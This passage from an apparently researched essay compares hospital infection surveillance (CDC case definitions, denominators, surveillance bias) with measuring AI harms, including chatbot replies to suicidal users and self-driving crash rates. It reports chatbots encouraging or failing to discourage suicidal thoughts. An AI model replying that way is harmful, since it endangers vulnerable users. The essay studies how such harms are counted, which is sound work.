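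The hospital's total was only 10% lower than the physicians', even though more than a fifth of the individual verdicts were wrong by the physicians' standard. Half of the missed cases involved *Staphylococcus aureus*, and many of the overcounted ones came from the abdomen, so a hospital with a different mix of patients could report a total well above or below its true figure. The errors also misdirect prevention, because staff who study only the official cases never look at the missed ones. *Classifying pediatric central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Monteon, Harik and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about children's hospitals, where the standard definition made comparison possible but also drew resources away from bloodstream infections outside it.

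The first two physicians to review each case in Kim's study agreed 94% of the time. But they worked in the same department and had no financial stake in the answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that thousands of hospitals could rely on their doctors' judgment once Medicare penalties depended on it.

### How consistently trained staff apply the rules

A detailed definition helps only if people apply it the same way. From 2010 to 2016, a team that included CDC staff published 22 short case studies in a professional journal, with multiple-choice questions that readers answered anonymously before seeing the solutions. Wright, Allen-Bridson and Hebden summarize the results in *Assessment of the accuracy and consistency in the application of standardized surveillance*. The 7,950 respondents gave 27,790 answers, of which 62.5% were correct. Where the survey asked about their jobs, nearly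 all respondents were infection preventionists.

Only 16% of respondents correctly answered the hardest question, about a patient whose temperature peaked at exactly 38°C and who had the same bacterium in both blood and urine. Nearly a third called this a urinary infection with symptoms, although a fever has to be above 38°C to count. About as many found no reportable infection because the patient had no symptoms, although symptoms aren't required when a recognized pathogen such as this one is in the blood. Infection preventionists did somewhat better overall than physicians (62% against 55%), and board certification made no detectable difference.

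The case studies probably understate everyday accuracy. Their writers often picked topics that confused people, and the respondents were volunteers. Still, other surveys had similar results. Wright and colleagues cite a US study in which respondents got 64.7% of yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get half right, and an Australian one with 64.9%. *Differences in identifying healthcare associated infections using clinical vignettes*, the Australian survey, asked respondents only about the kinds of infection they tracked. In a study of CLABSIs in children, staff matched CDC's expert 78% of the time.

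A 2021 survey in California covered a less self-selected group. The state health department gave three hypothetical cases to the person responsible for infection reporting at every general acute-care hospital, and 86% of hospitals responded. *Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals* (Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues, 2022) reports that 49.6% of the 345 hospitals got all three right and 12 hospitals got none right. Overall, about 76% of answers were correct.

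Hospitals can still be compared despite errors of this size if they all make them equally often and in the same direction. The comparison becomes misleading when hospitals have different habits for classifying cases. Suppose two hospitals provide the same care, and each has 20 clear infections and 20 borderline ones. If the first counts 15 of the borderline cases and the second counts 5, the first reports 35 infections and the second 25, so the first appears to have 40% more.

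### A change of wording that nearly halved an infection rate

In 2009 CDC stopped counting bacteria that caused no symptoms as a catheter-associated urinary tract infection (CAUTI). In January 2015 it narrowed the definition further, excluding yeast and other non-bacterial organisms, as well as bacteria below 100,000 colony-forming units per milliliter of urine, a laboratory measure of how many are present. Such changes had a clinical rationale, since yeast or a few bacteria in the urine of someone with a catheter are often harmless.

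Reported infections dropped as soon as the new definition took effect. *The impact of measurement changes on evaluating hospital performance* (2019) examined 592 hospitals and attributed the entire immediate decline, which Medical Xpress (2019) reported as 42%, to the new definition. A separate study of intensive care units, *Impact and limitations of the 2015 national health and safety network* (2017), found that the new definition cut rates by about 50%, mainly because it excluded yeast. The definition changed at about the same time as Medicare's financial incentives came in, so anyone who looked only at the trend could have credited the incentives.

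The revision also made hospitals' scores look better. A hospital with 10 infections against a prediction of 10 has a standardized infection ratio (SIR) of 1.0. If a new definition excludes 42% of its cases while the prediction is still based on the old one, its SIR falls to 0.58 and the hospital appears to have improved greatly. Hsu's study found that more hospitals had favorable ratios after the revision, for reasons unrelated to patient safety. CDC later moved to a 2015 baseline, so observed and predicted infections were again based on the same definition.

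Some of the excluded infections may have been counted instead as central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSIs). A bloodstream infection can count as secondary to a urinary infection only if the patient meets the urinary definition. After 2015, a patient with yeast in both urine and blood could no longer meet it, so the case could count as a CLABSI if the patient had a central line. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections* cites earlier research in which the change to the CAUTI definition increased reportable CLABSIs. It adds that the revisions do not seem to have changed how often urine cultures came back positive.

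An AI company that changes its criteria could accidentally produce a similar drop in its reported harm rate. Researchers could trace the hospital drop to the changed definition because CDC had kept both the old and new versions public.

### The pneumonia that stopped being reported

Ventilator-associated pneumonia, a lung infection in patients on breathing machines, is harder to define than a bloodstream infection because no single laboratory test can diagnose it. Reviewers must interpret chest X-rays and symptoms in very sick people who often have other lung problems. Wright and colleagues cite a study of randomly selected US hospitals in which staff applied the criteria to possible cases almost at random.

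Hospitals nevertheless reported that ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) had fallen by as much as 71% between 2006 and 2012, according to CDC figures cited in RT Magazine's *VAP Rates Not Decreasing After All*. Mark Metersky, a lung specialist at the University of Connecticut, and colleagues checked this against a separate federal program that reviews patients' charts. Their sample was 1,856 Medicare patients who had needed a ventilator for at least two days, according to UConn Today's *Pneumonia Rates Linked to Hospital Ventilators Have Not Dropped, Says Study* (2016). The reviewers counted a case if the patient had a new X-ray finding, a physician's diagnosis of pneumonia and an order for antibiotics. By that measure, 10.8% of patients developed pneumonia in 2005–2006 and 9.7% in 2012–2013, as Southwest Journal of Pulmonary and Critical Care's *VAP Rates Unchanged* (2016) reports.

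The sample was small, so pneumonia could have fallen by a third, or even by half, without the study detecting it. A 71% fall is much less consistent with the data, because it would have brought the rate down to about 3%, below the later period's 95% confidence interval of 5.1% to 14.9%. The chart reviewers also relied on doctors' diagnoses, which are subjective too, but those doctors were making diagnoses to treat patients, not to report a rate. Metersky thought biased reporting to CDC was the most likely explanation, and that differences in definitions or patients were very unlikely to account for so large a gap. Staff under pressure to lower the rate can bias it without breaking the rules, by deciding that each doubtful X-ray does not show pneumonia.

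By then, CDC had stopped relying on the diagnosis of pneumonia. Adult units now report ventilator-associated events, which are identified first from the machine's settings. An event occurs when a patient who has been stable needs markedly more oxygen or pressure for at least two days. Two reviewers can read those settings from a chart and agree, and software can also read them. But an event may come from fluid in the lungs or a collapsed lung as well as from pneumonia. *Surveillance versus clinical adjudication* says the switch was meant to reduce subjectivity and concerns about how well surveillance matches clinical judgment, but according to its title, differences persist. Under CDC's 2025 manual, adult hospital units can still record ventilator pneumonia for their own use, but CDC leaves those records out of its published reports.

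### Three events an AI company could count

With AI, we have to choose which event to count before we can word its definition. For suicide alone there are three candidate events, and the estimates that Mengesha and colleagues collected for US users in 2025 differ widely between them.

| Event | What happens | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User in distress | Someone seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | about 12 million conversations |
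| Faulty response | The chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them | about 4 million conversations |
| Injury | Someone is physically harmed | a handful of news reports |

For the last row, the AI Incident Database listed six individual cases, a few of which may have involved suicidal thoughts without an injury. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, listed three. Both depend on journalists hearing about a case, so the true number is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

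A company has little control over how many distressed people use its product but a great deal over how the product replies. The public cares most about injuries, which the company almost never sees. OpenAI's published user estimates count distressed users, while Anthropic's category of reality distortion mostly concerns replies.

A faulty response is more like a lapse in technique than a hospital infection. CDC has a separate module in which hospitals record whether staff followed the recommended steps when inserting a central line, and a missed step may or may not lead to an infection. Likewise, a bad reply to a suicidal person may do serious harm or none. A company that reports faulty responses is reporting on the quality of its care, and someone else has to show that better care leads to fewer injuries.

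### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices explicit with a question template called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They modeled it on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. To fill in the four blanks, an analyst has to decide, for example, whether the subjects are people or conversations. The template also helps reveal definitions that are too narrow. If the subjects are teenagers and the event is a suicide assisted by a chatbot, a search finds few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived.

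Their case study on self-harm shows both the uses and the limits of the format. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied rates of undesired replies, also derived from OpenAI's figures, of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. By this estimate, failing conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, even though the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

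They label this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. After allowing for uncertainty, their model gave that label a 58.6% probability, compared with 31.6% for an unclassifiable trend and 9.8% for an escalating one.

The 4 million figure is probably far too high, because the rates of undesired replies come from conversations that OpenAI picked because they were difficult. The data also don't match the question. The question covers anyone who seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent. "Fail to discourage" has no criteria of its own, so in practice it means whatever OpenAI's graders marked as undesired. SORT requires an analyst to state the question precisely, but a reviewer still needs a case definition that specifies how to classify an actual transcript.

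### A trial definition

A definition of a faulty response to a suicidal user, built on CDC's pattern, might count a conversation as a case if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The user explicitly expresses suicidal thoughts, a plan or an intention, or drops two separate hints of them in different messages.
2. The statement or hints concern the user, and not a fictional character, another person or a quoted text.
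3. After that point, and before the conversation ends, the chatbot encourages suicide, gives information that would make an attempt easier, or helps the user hide the danger from others. Alternatively, none of its next three replies acknowledges the danger and points to human help.
4. The conversation has not already produced a case in the previous 14 days.

Fiction is hard to classify. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a teenager takes an overdose, and the chatbot writes it with accurate medical detail. The second condition excludes this, which is correct if the user is a novelist but misses a real case if the user is the teenager. Dropping the condition would add many crime writers' requests to the count. It might be better to keep the condition but count usable detail about methods regardless of who asked or what form it took. Without some such exception, companies would not have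 to count harmful responses in fiction and roleplay, where Transluce found that even newer models still sometimes respond poorly.

An ambiguous hint is harder to classify. A user who has just lost a job writes, "My family will be better off soon," and the chatbot offers résumé tips. Because this is only one hint, the conversation doesn't count as a case. The rule follows CDC's treatment of common commensals, where a weak sign needs a second one to confirm it. CDC can list the organisms, but nobody can list every way of hinting at suicide, so reviewers would probably disagree most often here. The rule could also favor chatbots that avoid the subject, because gently asking what the user means may draw out an explicit statement, after which every reply can be scored. If the chatbot changes the subject instead, the user may never give a second hint, and the conversation isn't counted.

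The open-ended window catches failures that come late in a long conversation. Suppose a user mentions wanting to die in the tenth message and gets a good answer. Hundreds of messages later, the user asks for help with a farewell letter to a sister, and the chatbot polishes the prose. This counts as a case, as it should, since models have tended to get worse over long conversations. But the window would also cover someone who recovered months ago and now asks an innocent question about the safe dose of a medicine. CDC can close its window the day after a line comes out, while suicidal thoughts have no equally visible end. The 14-day limit creates a different distortion, because 40 terrible replies in one week count the same as a single slip.

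The last test is a user who hides their intent completely by posing as a nursing student and asking what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The chatbot answers, and the user takes an overdose. This does not count as a case, which is fair as a judgment of the reply, because nothing in the conversation revealed the user's intent. A reviewer who knew the outcome might well find hints anyway, so reviewers should score transcripts without knowing it. Under this definition, a company could truthfully report no faulty responses in a year when some of its users died after using its product.

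Still, the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That is not obviously worse than hospital staff do on CDC's case studies, although agreeing with a colleague is easier than matching an official answer. The hospital method of testing would also transfer directly to AI companies. Before anyone published a rate, reviewers at each company could score the same few dozen difficult transcripts, and an outside body could publish how often they agreed. If two companies' reviewers disagreed on a third of the transcripts, a modest difference between the companies' rates would mean very little.

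### Association and cause

A central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) only has to be associated with a central line, so the count can include infections that the line didn't cause. Hospitals can tolerate these errors because a central line is a well-understood route for bacteria into the blood, and because laboratory tests can often trace an infection to another part of the body.

A rule based on timing alone would be nearly useless for injuries after chatbot use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there are 243 million weekly US users. If those people die by suicide at the general US rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 34,000 of them will do so every year even if chatbots influence no one. A rule that counted every suicide within a week of a conversation would include most of those deaths. Reviewers also could not rule out causes such as debt, grief and depression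 the way CDC's reviewers rule out other sources of an infection, because there is no organism to match.

Counting only deaths that follow a faulty response would lower the number, but it could still include deaths the chatbot didn't cause. People in the deepest crisis may have the longest and most difficult conversations, where chatbots are more likely to fail, and they are also the most likely to die whatever the chatbot writes. Investigators can sometimes learn more about a single death by reading the whole transcript and talking to the family, but they can't do that for thousands of cases every quarter.

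Measuring the rate of faulty responses avoids most of this problem, because the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and nobody has to decide what the user would otherwise have done. Finding out whether faulty responses lead to injuries would take separate research that follows users over time and compares people in similar distress who received better and worse responses.

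## Choosing the unit of exposure

Reviewers who agree on a case definition can count faulty responses, but turning the count into a rate requires a measure of exposure. Santoro calls the lack of one the "denominator problem". In most areas of AI, the available figures on use don't measure opportunities for harm. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, for example, but discrimination happens in individual hiring decisions, and nobody counts the decisions that AI influences.

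Researchers who lack a denominator have to improvise one. To adjust for the spread of deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark code projects. They combined the stars of eight major tools and let each star lose half its weight every two years. This measure may track programmers' interest in deepfakes fairly well, but it can't show how many fake videos people made.

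### Line-days and the cost of removing lines

Hospitals have a better option, which is to count line-days, the total number of days that patients have a central line. This count leaves out patients without a line, who cannot get a central line infection, and gives more weight to a patient who has a line for ten days than to one who has it for two. But device counts still depend on small details. *Effect of Time of Daily Data Collection*, a study at one children's hospital, found that the total for urinary catheters varied with the hour at which staff counted them, partly because some catheters go in for morning surgery and come out that afternoon.

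A more serious flaw appears when a hospital removes lines that patients don't need. Suppose a hospital with 40,000 patient-days a year does this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLABSIs | 10 | 8 |
| Central line-days | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| CLABSIs per 1,000 line-days | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| CLABSIs per 10,000 patient-days | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Line-days per patient-day | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Infections fell by a fifth, yet the rate per line-day rose by a third. If nothing else changed, the 4,000 line-days the hospital eliminated had accounted for only two infections, or 0.5 per 1,000. Those line-days came mostly from healthier patients who could manage without a line. The remaining patients were already at higher risk, and the healthier ones no longer lower the average rate.

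*Catheter associated urinary tract infections*, a review, warns that good prevention can raise the rate in this way. Individual hospitals show parts of the pattern. In *Successful reduction of urinary catheter placement for correct and incorrect indications*, a prevention program cut catheter use from 1,898 to 1,269 days per 10,000 bed-days. The typical catheter then stayed in for 7.4 days, up from 5.8. That increase would be expected if staff had mostly avoided using catheters in the short, easy cases, but it could be due to chance. *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion Is Associated with a Reduction* describes a children's intensive care unit that reduced catheter use without a significant change in infections per catheter-day. A steady rate over fewer catheter-days means fewer infections, but the usual rate does not reflect that reduction. However, the study recorded only 52 infections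 in just over four years, so it could have missed a real change in the rate.

One remedy is to divide by patient-days, the total days that all patients spend on the unit, with or without a device. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* suggests this for units that have greatly reduced catheter use. Hospitals also calculate a device utilization ratio, which is device-days divided by patient-days (the last row of the table). The figures are connected:

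infections per patient-day = infections per line-day × device utilization ratio

The rate per line-day mostly reflects how well staff look after lines, and the utilization ratio reflects how readily they use them. Both can worsen at once. *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic, central-line–associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI)* reports that during the pandemic CLABSIs rose by 51% per line-day and 63% per patient-day, which implies that line use per patient-day rose by about 8%.

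The standardized infection ratio (SIR) has the same flaw as the line-day rate, because CDC predicts infections from the line-days a hospital actually had. If CDC's models predict one infection per 1,000 line-days, the SIR of the hospital in the table rises from 1.0 to 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* describes a population version that replaces actual line-days with the number the models predict. If that number is 10,000, the hospital's ratio falls to 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

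A hospital that opens a ward for routine hip replacements adds thousands of patient-days but hardly any central lines, so its rate of central-line infections per patient-day falls even though no patient is safer. It is better to publish the rates per patient-day and per central-line-day together.

### Users, messages, hours and tasks

An AI company has more units to choose from, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose companies A and B each find 1,000 faulty responses in a month:

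| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 5 million |
| Messages per user | 10 | 40 |
| Total messages | 100 million | 200 million |
| Faulty responses per million users | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty responses per million messages | 10 | 5 |

B's chatbot fails half as often per message as A's, but B's users encounter twice as many failures on average because they send four times as many messages. The hospital formula also applies here, with messages per user replacing the utilization ratio. For B, 5 failures per million messages times 40 messages per user gives 200 failures per million users.

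A rate per message therefore does not reflect how strongly a product encourages people to keep talking. If B added features that doubled the time lonely users spent chatting, and failures doubled too, its rate per message would not change, but its rate per user would double. The rate per user is probably closer to what the public wants to know.

Counting harms per conversation doesn't solve the problem. If A's conversations average two messages and B's average 20, A has 20 faulty responses per million conversations and B has 100, so B now looks five times as bad. What counts as a conversation also depends on the app's design, since one app may keep a single thread going for months while another starts a new one each time. User counts depend on the period. Someone who opens a chatbot once a year counts toward the annual total but only one of the 52 weekly totals. These differences can be large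 in practice. OpenAI's psychosis estimate is seven times as high per user as per message.

Hours of use might suit voice assistants and companion apps, where prolonged contact is part of the concern. But a chat window can stay open when no one is using it, so companies would need a common rule for when to stop counting time.

Messages are a nearly useless unit for agents, which can take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Tasks are a more natural unit, but one task may be to rename a file and another to rewrite a company's billing system. As people hand over longer jobs, harm per task would tend to rise even if agents made no more mistakes per step. For some harms, counting only the actions that could cause them, such as deleting data or sending money, would be better and much closer to counting line-days.

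### Counting only conversations at risk

The same idea can work for chatbots. Most messages give a chatbot no chance to mishandle a suicidal user, so Mengesha and colleagues leave those messages out of their denominator for self-harm.

This denominator had to be built from proxies. The number of US chatbot users was estimated as 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, scaled up using shares of web traffic. Applying OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT to all of them assumes that people who use companion apps are no more likely to be in crisis than ChatGPT users. Google had not released an equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026. The method also counts a person only once if they have several such conversations in a week, and may count a conversation twice if it runs into the next week.

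A company could replace most of these assumptions with a direct count, but it would first have to detect the conversations. This can be harder than counting central lines, which a nurse can see, because users may hide suicidal thoughts. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations with suicidal users in a month. The user is explicit in 60,000 of them, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those, or 3,000. The user only hints in the other 40,000, and the chatbot fails in 20% of those, or 8,000. The true failure rate is 11%.

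If the company detects only the explicit conversations, it reports 5%. If it detects all 100,000 but also flags another 100,000 harmless ones, it reports 5.5%. Either error makes the chatbot look about twice as safe as it is.

Using at-risk conversations as the denominator can also hide harm that the product creates. If a companion app made its users more despondent, it would generate more at-risk conversations, and if it answered most of them properly, its failure rate might improve. Publishing the share of all conversations that are at risk, much as hospitals calculate device utilization, would at least reveal the increase, though not whether the app caused it.

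### Miles and the federal crash reports

The obvious unit of exposure for self-driving cars is the mile. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report their total autonomous miles every year. Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist, which is close to true in California but too generous for the country as a whole.

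The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. It publishes the reports with a warning, in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The federal data therefore provide crash counts but not the exposure needed to calculate crash rates.

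NHTSA changed which crashes count in the numerator on June 16, 2025. Until then, companies had to report crashes with any property damage if the automated driving system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a vehicle tow, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report other crashes monthly, and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car did the striking.

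NHTSA now counts a $500 dent if the self-driving car backs into a van, but not if the van backs into the car. It made this change to filter out minor bumps to stationary cars, which seldom help it find defects. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, stopped comparing its total crash rate with a human benchmark because no data on human drivers have the same asymmetry (Waymo, 2025). It expects its comparisons of injury and airbag-deployment rates to be unaffected.

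NHTSA also stopped requiring a monthly report from companies that had no crashes, whereas hospitals must still report having no infections.

### One company's crash rate

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most studies of crash rates are about Waymo. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on federal crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population.

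*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It started with 1,692 federal reports about self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 separate incidents after duplicates were removed. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as driving over small debris. That left 736 incidents.

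Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads in the same areas, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

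That judgment about the police greatly changes the result. Before the researchers applied it, their sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Dividing all of those by the same mileage gives about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The cars therefore look either much more dangerous than people or much safer, depending on the case definition. The narrower definition is subjective but fairer, because the human figure includes only crashes that someone reported to the police. It may still overstate Waymo's rate relative to the human one, since the federal data mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged clearly reportable.

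Miles driven are not the right exposure for every harm, either. The car was empty in 31 of those 64 Waymo crashes, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Miles with a passenger aboard would be a better denominator for injuries to people in the car, but Waymo does not publish them separately.

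Teoh and colleagues accept that an empty car is a real benefit to the public because it exposes fewer people to injury, but they add that this benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis increase traffic. A rate per mile would not show this, just as a rate per line-day does not show that a hospital is using too many lines.

### Why the firms still can't be compared

These studies don't show whether Waymo is safer than its competitors. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, a General Motors company that ended its driverless operations in October 2023, but without comparable mileage they could not calculate its crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, but only in San Francisco.

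Companies also fill in the same federal form differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021 to 2024 data for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

Towing is also an unreliable measure of crash severity, though it looks objective, because fleet operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, regardless of the damage. In Jang's data from 2021 to 2026, tow trucks took only the self-driving car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the self-driving car is more often the one hit while standing still. NHTSA also warns that manufacturers whose vehicles transmit more data learn of more crashes and therefore report more, especially for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars.

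Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying that it would change the program's focus and burden. It described crash reporting as an early-warning system for defects, not one designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still request mileage when it investigates a company. Its decision is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since one well-described crash can expose a faulty sensor even when total mileage is unknown. But without regular mileage reports, the public cannot routinely compare companies' crash rates, even in automated driving, the area of AI where exposure is easiest to measure.

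That could change, because NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the Office of Management and Budget lists a separate NHTSA rulemaking that would identify metrics for tracking the safety of automated driving.

### News reports against mandatory reports

California's mandatory collision reports and the AI Incident Database show little agreement on when risk rose and fell. Abraham and colleagues also found little relation between the two sources' monthly numbers. The correlation was 0.123 for January 2019 to February 2025, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a reporting delay of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

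The news-based database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision to California every month. It also showed none of the three shifts that appeared in the mandatory data in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. Abraham and colleagues link these shifts to changes in testing during the pandemic and to Cruise's suspension.

Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by autonomous miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles declined. They take this to suggest that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The incident count also depends on which crashes journalists happened to cover, and accurate mileage data cannot correct for that.

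## Finding the cases

Hospitals and AI companies find only some of the harm that occurs. Suppose two hospitals each have 20 bloodstream infections over 10,000 line-days, and both apply CDC's definition correctly to every case they examine. The first has enough staff to follow up every suspicious result and finds 18 of the infections, while the second finds 10. They publish rates of 1.8 and 1.0 per 1,000 line-days, so the more thorough hospital appears nearly twice as dangerous, an effect called surveillance bias.

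Two numbers describe how well a reporter finds cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases found (90% at the first hospital and 50% at the second), and specificity is the share of non-cases left out. Nobody could calculate either number from the published rates, because those rates don't show how many infections were missed.

### Staff counts against a computer's

*Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* (Lin, Hota and colleagues, 2010) measured how much this matters. The study calculated the rate of central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSIs) in two ways for each of 20 intensive care units at four medical centers, using data from 2004 to 2007 that covered about 166,000 central line-days. One rate used the cases that infection preventionists had found in their ordinary work, without knowing that they were part of a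 study. The other used cases found by a computer algorithm that applied an adapted version of the same CDC definitions.

The correlation between the staff's rates and the algorithm's was only 0.34. The two would have risen and fallen together if staff everywhere had missed the same share of cases. The correlation ranged from 0.83 at one medical center to 0.10 at another, though these estimates are imprecise because each center had so few units. Of the four centers, the one with the lowest rate by the staff's count (2.4 infections per 1,000 line-days) had the highest by the algorithm's (12.6), so a patient who chose it for its low published rate might have faced the highest risk of infection.

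The algorithm's typical rate was nearly three times the staff's, so the algorithm may have overcounted. *Multicenter evaluation of computer automated versus traditional surveillance of hospital-acquired bloodstream infections* (Lin, Woeltje and colleagues, 2014) checked this with 664 episodes in which a patient's blood had tested positive. Experienced reviewers, who didn't know how the algorithm or the staff had classified each episode, reviewed the records using a step-by-step worksheet, skipping only some apparent contaminants. They counted 213 CLABSIs. The algorithm had counted 266, about a quarter too many, and the hospital staff had counted 145, about a third too few.

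But the algorithm's accuracy was similar in all eight units, while the staff's varied widely. Staff agreed least with the reviewers in the units that reported the lowest rates, so some of those low rates probably reflected missed cases more than good care. A method that overcounts by a quarter everywhere is better for ranking hospitals than one whose accuracy varies between them.

Some of the variation comes from judgment. Lin and colleagues cite another study in which infection preventionists reviewed identical records and classified from 14% to 39% of them as CLABSIs. Hospitals also differ in the number and expertise of their infection preventionists and the quality of their computer systems, all of which affect how thoroughly they can search for infections.

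### What state reviewers found in the charts

Several state health departments have checked hospitals' reports by sending their own reviewers to read the charts. In Connecticut, all 30 acute care hospitals began mandatory reporting in 2008. *Validation of the surveillance and reporting of central line-associated bloodstream infection data* (Backman, Melchreit and Rodriguez, 2010) describes a review of intensive care patients there who had positive blood cultures in the last three months of that year. The main reviewer did not know which infections the hospitals had reported.

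The review identified 48 CLABSIs. Hospitals had reported 23 and missed 25, or 52%, and had also reported four infections that did not qualify. The reviewers calculated a rate of 3.51 per 1,000 line-days, compared with the 1.97 that hospitals had reported. All 25 missed infections were at 13 hospitals. Some of the other 17 hospitals may have had no infections to miss, but any that found all of theirs looked worse than they should have compared with the 13.

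Hospitals missed most of these cases because they misread the definition, especially by deciding that an infection had started elsewhere in the body. In half of the hospitals, an infectious disease specialist with no training in CDC's surveillance rules made the final decision. Hospitals missed other cases because they didn't investigate them. Several assumed that any infection found in blood drawn in the emergency department had begun before admission. Backman and colleagues could find no explanation for four of the 25 except a lapse in surveillance.

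Colorado's reviewers did the same for the first quarter of 2010 and found that hospitals had missed 18 of 55 CLABSIs, or 33% (Rich, Reese and colleagues, 2013, *Assessment of the quality of publicly reported central line-associated bloodstream infection data*). Bagchi, Watkins and colleagues (2018) pooled results from at least 23 states in *State health department validations of central line–associated bloodstream infection events*. Average sensitivity was 82.9%, so hospitals missed about 17% of CLABSIs. Average specificity was 98.5%, so they wrongly reported about 1.5% of the events that were not CLABSIs.

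More recent figures look better, but they come from few hospitals. The Virginia Department of Health's *Statewide Summary Report of NHSN External Data Validation* (2024) found no errors in 320 cases from 2023. Only eight of the state's 78 acute care hospitals volunteered, and only 15 of the cases were CLABSIs. Hospitals that usually missed one infection in ten would still have had about a one-in-five chance of getting all 15 right.

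Familiarity with the rules seems to help hospitals report infections accurately. *A survey study of the association between active utilization of National Healthcare* (Adams Barker, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 41 hospitals, 72% of those that used CDC's surveillance resources reported CLABSIs accurately, compared with 38% of the others. The hospitals that used the resources may also have had more staff time for surveillance.

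These chart reviews can test and correct a hospital's count, but they usually start from a list of positive blood cultures. If a hospital's doctors seldom order blood cultures, some infections never reach the list, and a reviewer could miss them and find the hospital's reporting perfect.

### How testing changes an infection rate

The number of reported cases of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhea, depends heavily on testing. Hospitals report a case when a laboratory test is positive, which removes most of the judgment that makes CLABSIs hard to count. But hospitals choose which test to use. A toxin test detects the poison the bacterium produces, while a more sensitive genetic test detects its DNA.

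*Failure of Risk-Adjustment by Test Method for C. difficile Laboratory-Identified Event Reporting* (Marra, Edmond and colleagues, 2017) compared the toxin test and the genetic test at the University of Iowa's hospital, which was using both. With the toxin test, the hospital's standardized infection ratio (SIR) was 0.5, meaning half as many infections as CDC predicted. With the genetic test it was 0.95, close to the predicted number. The patients and their care were the same. CDC's prediction already adjusted for the type of test, but by much too little for this hospital.

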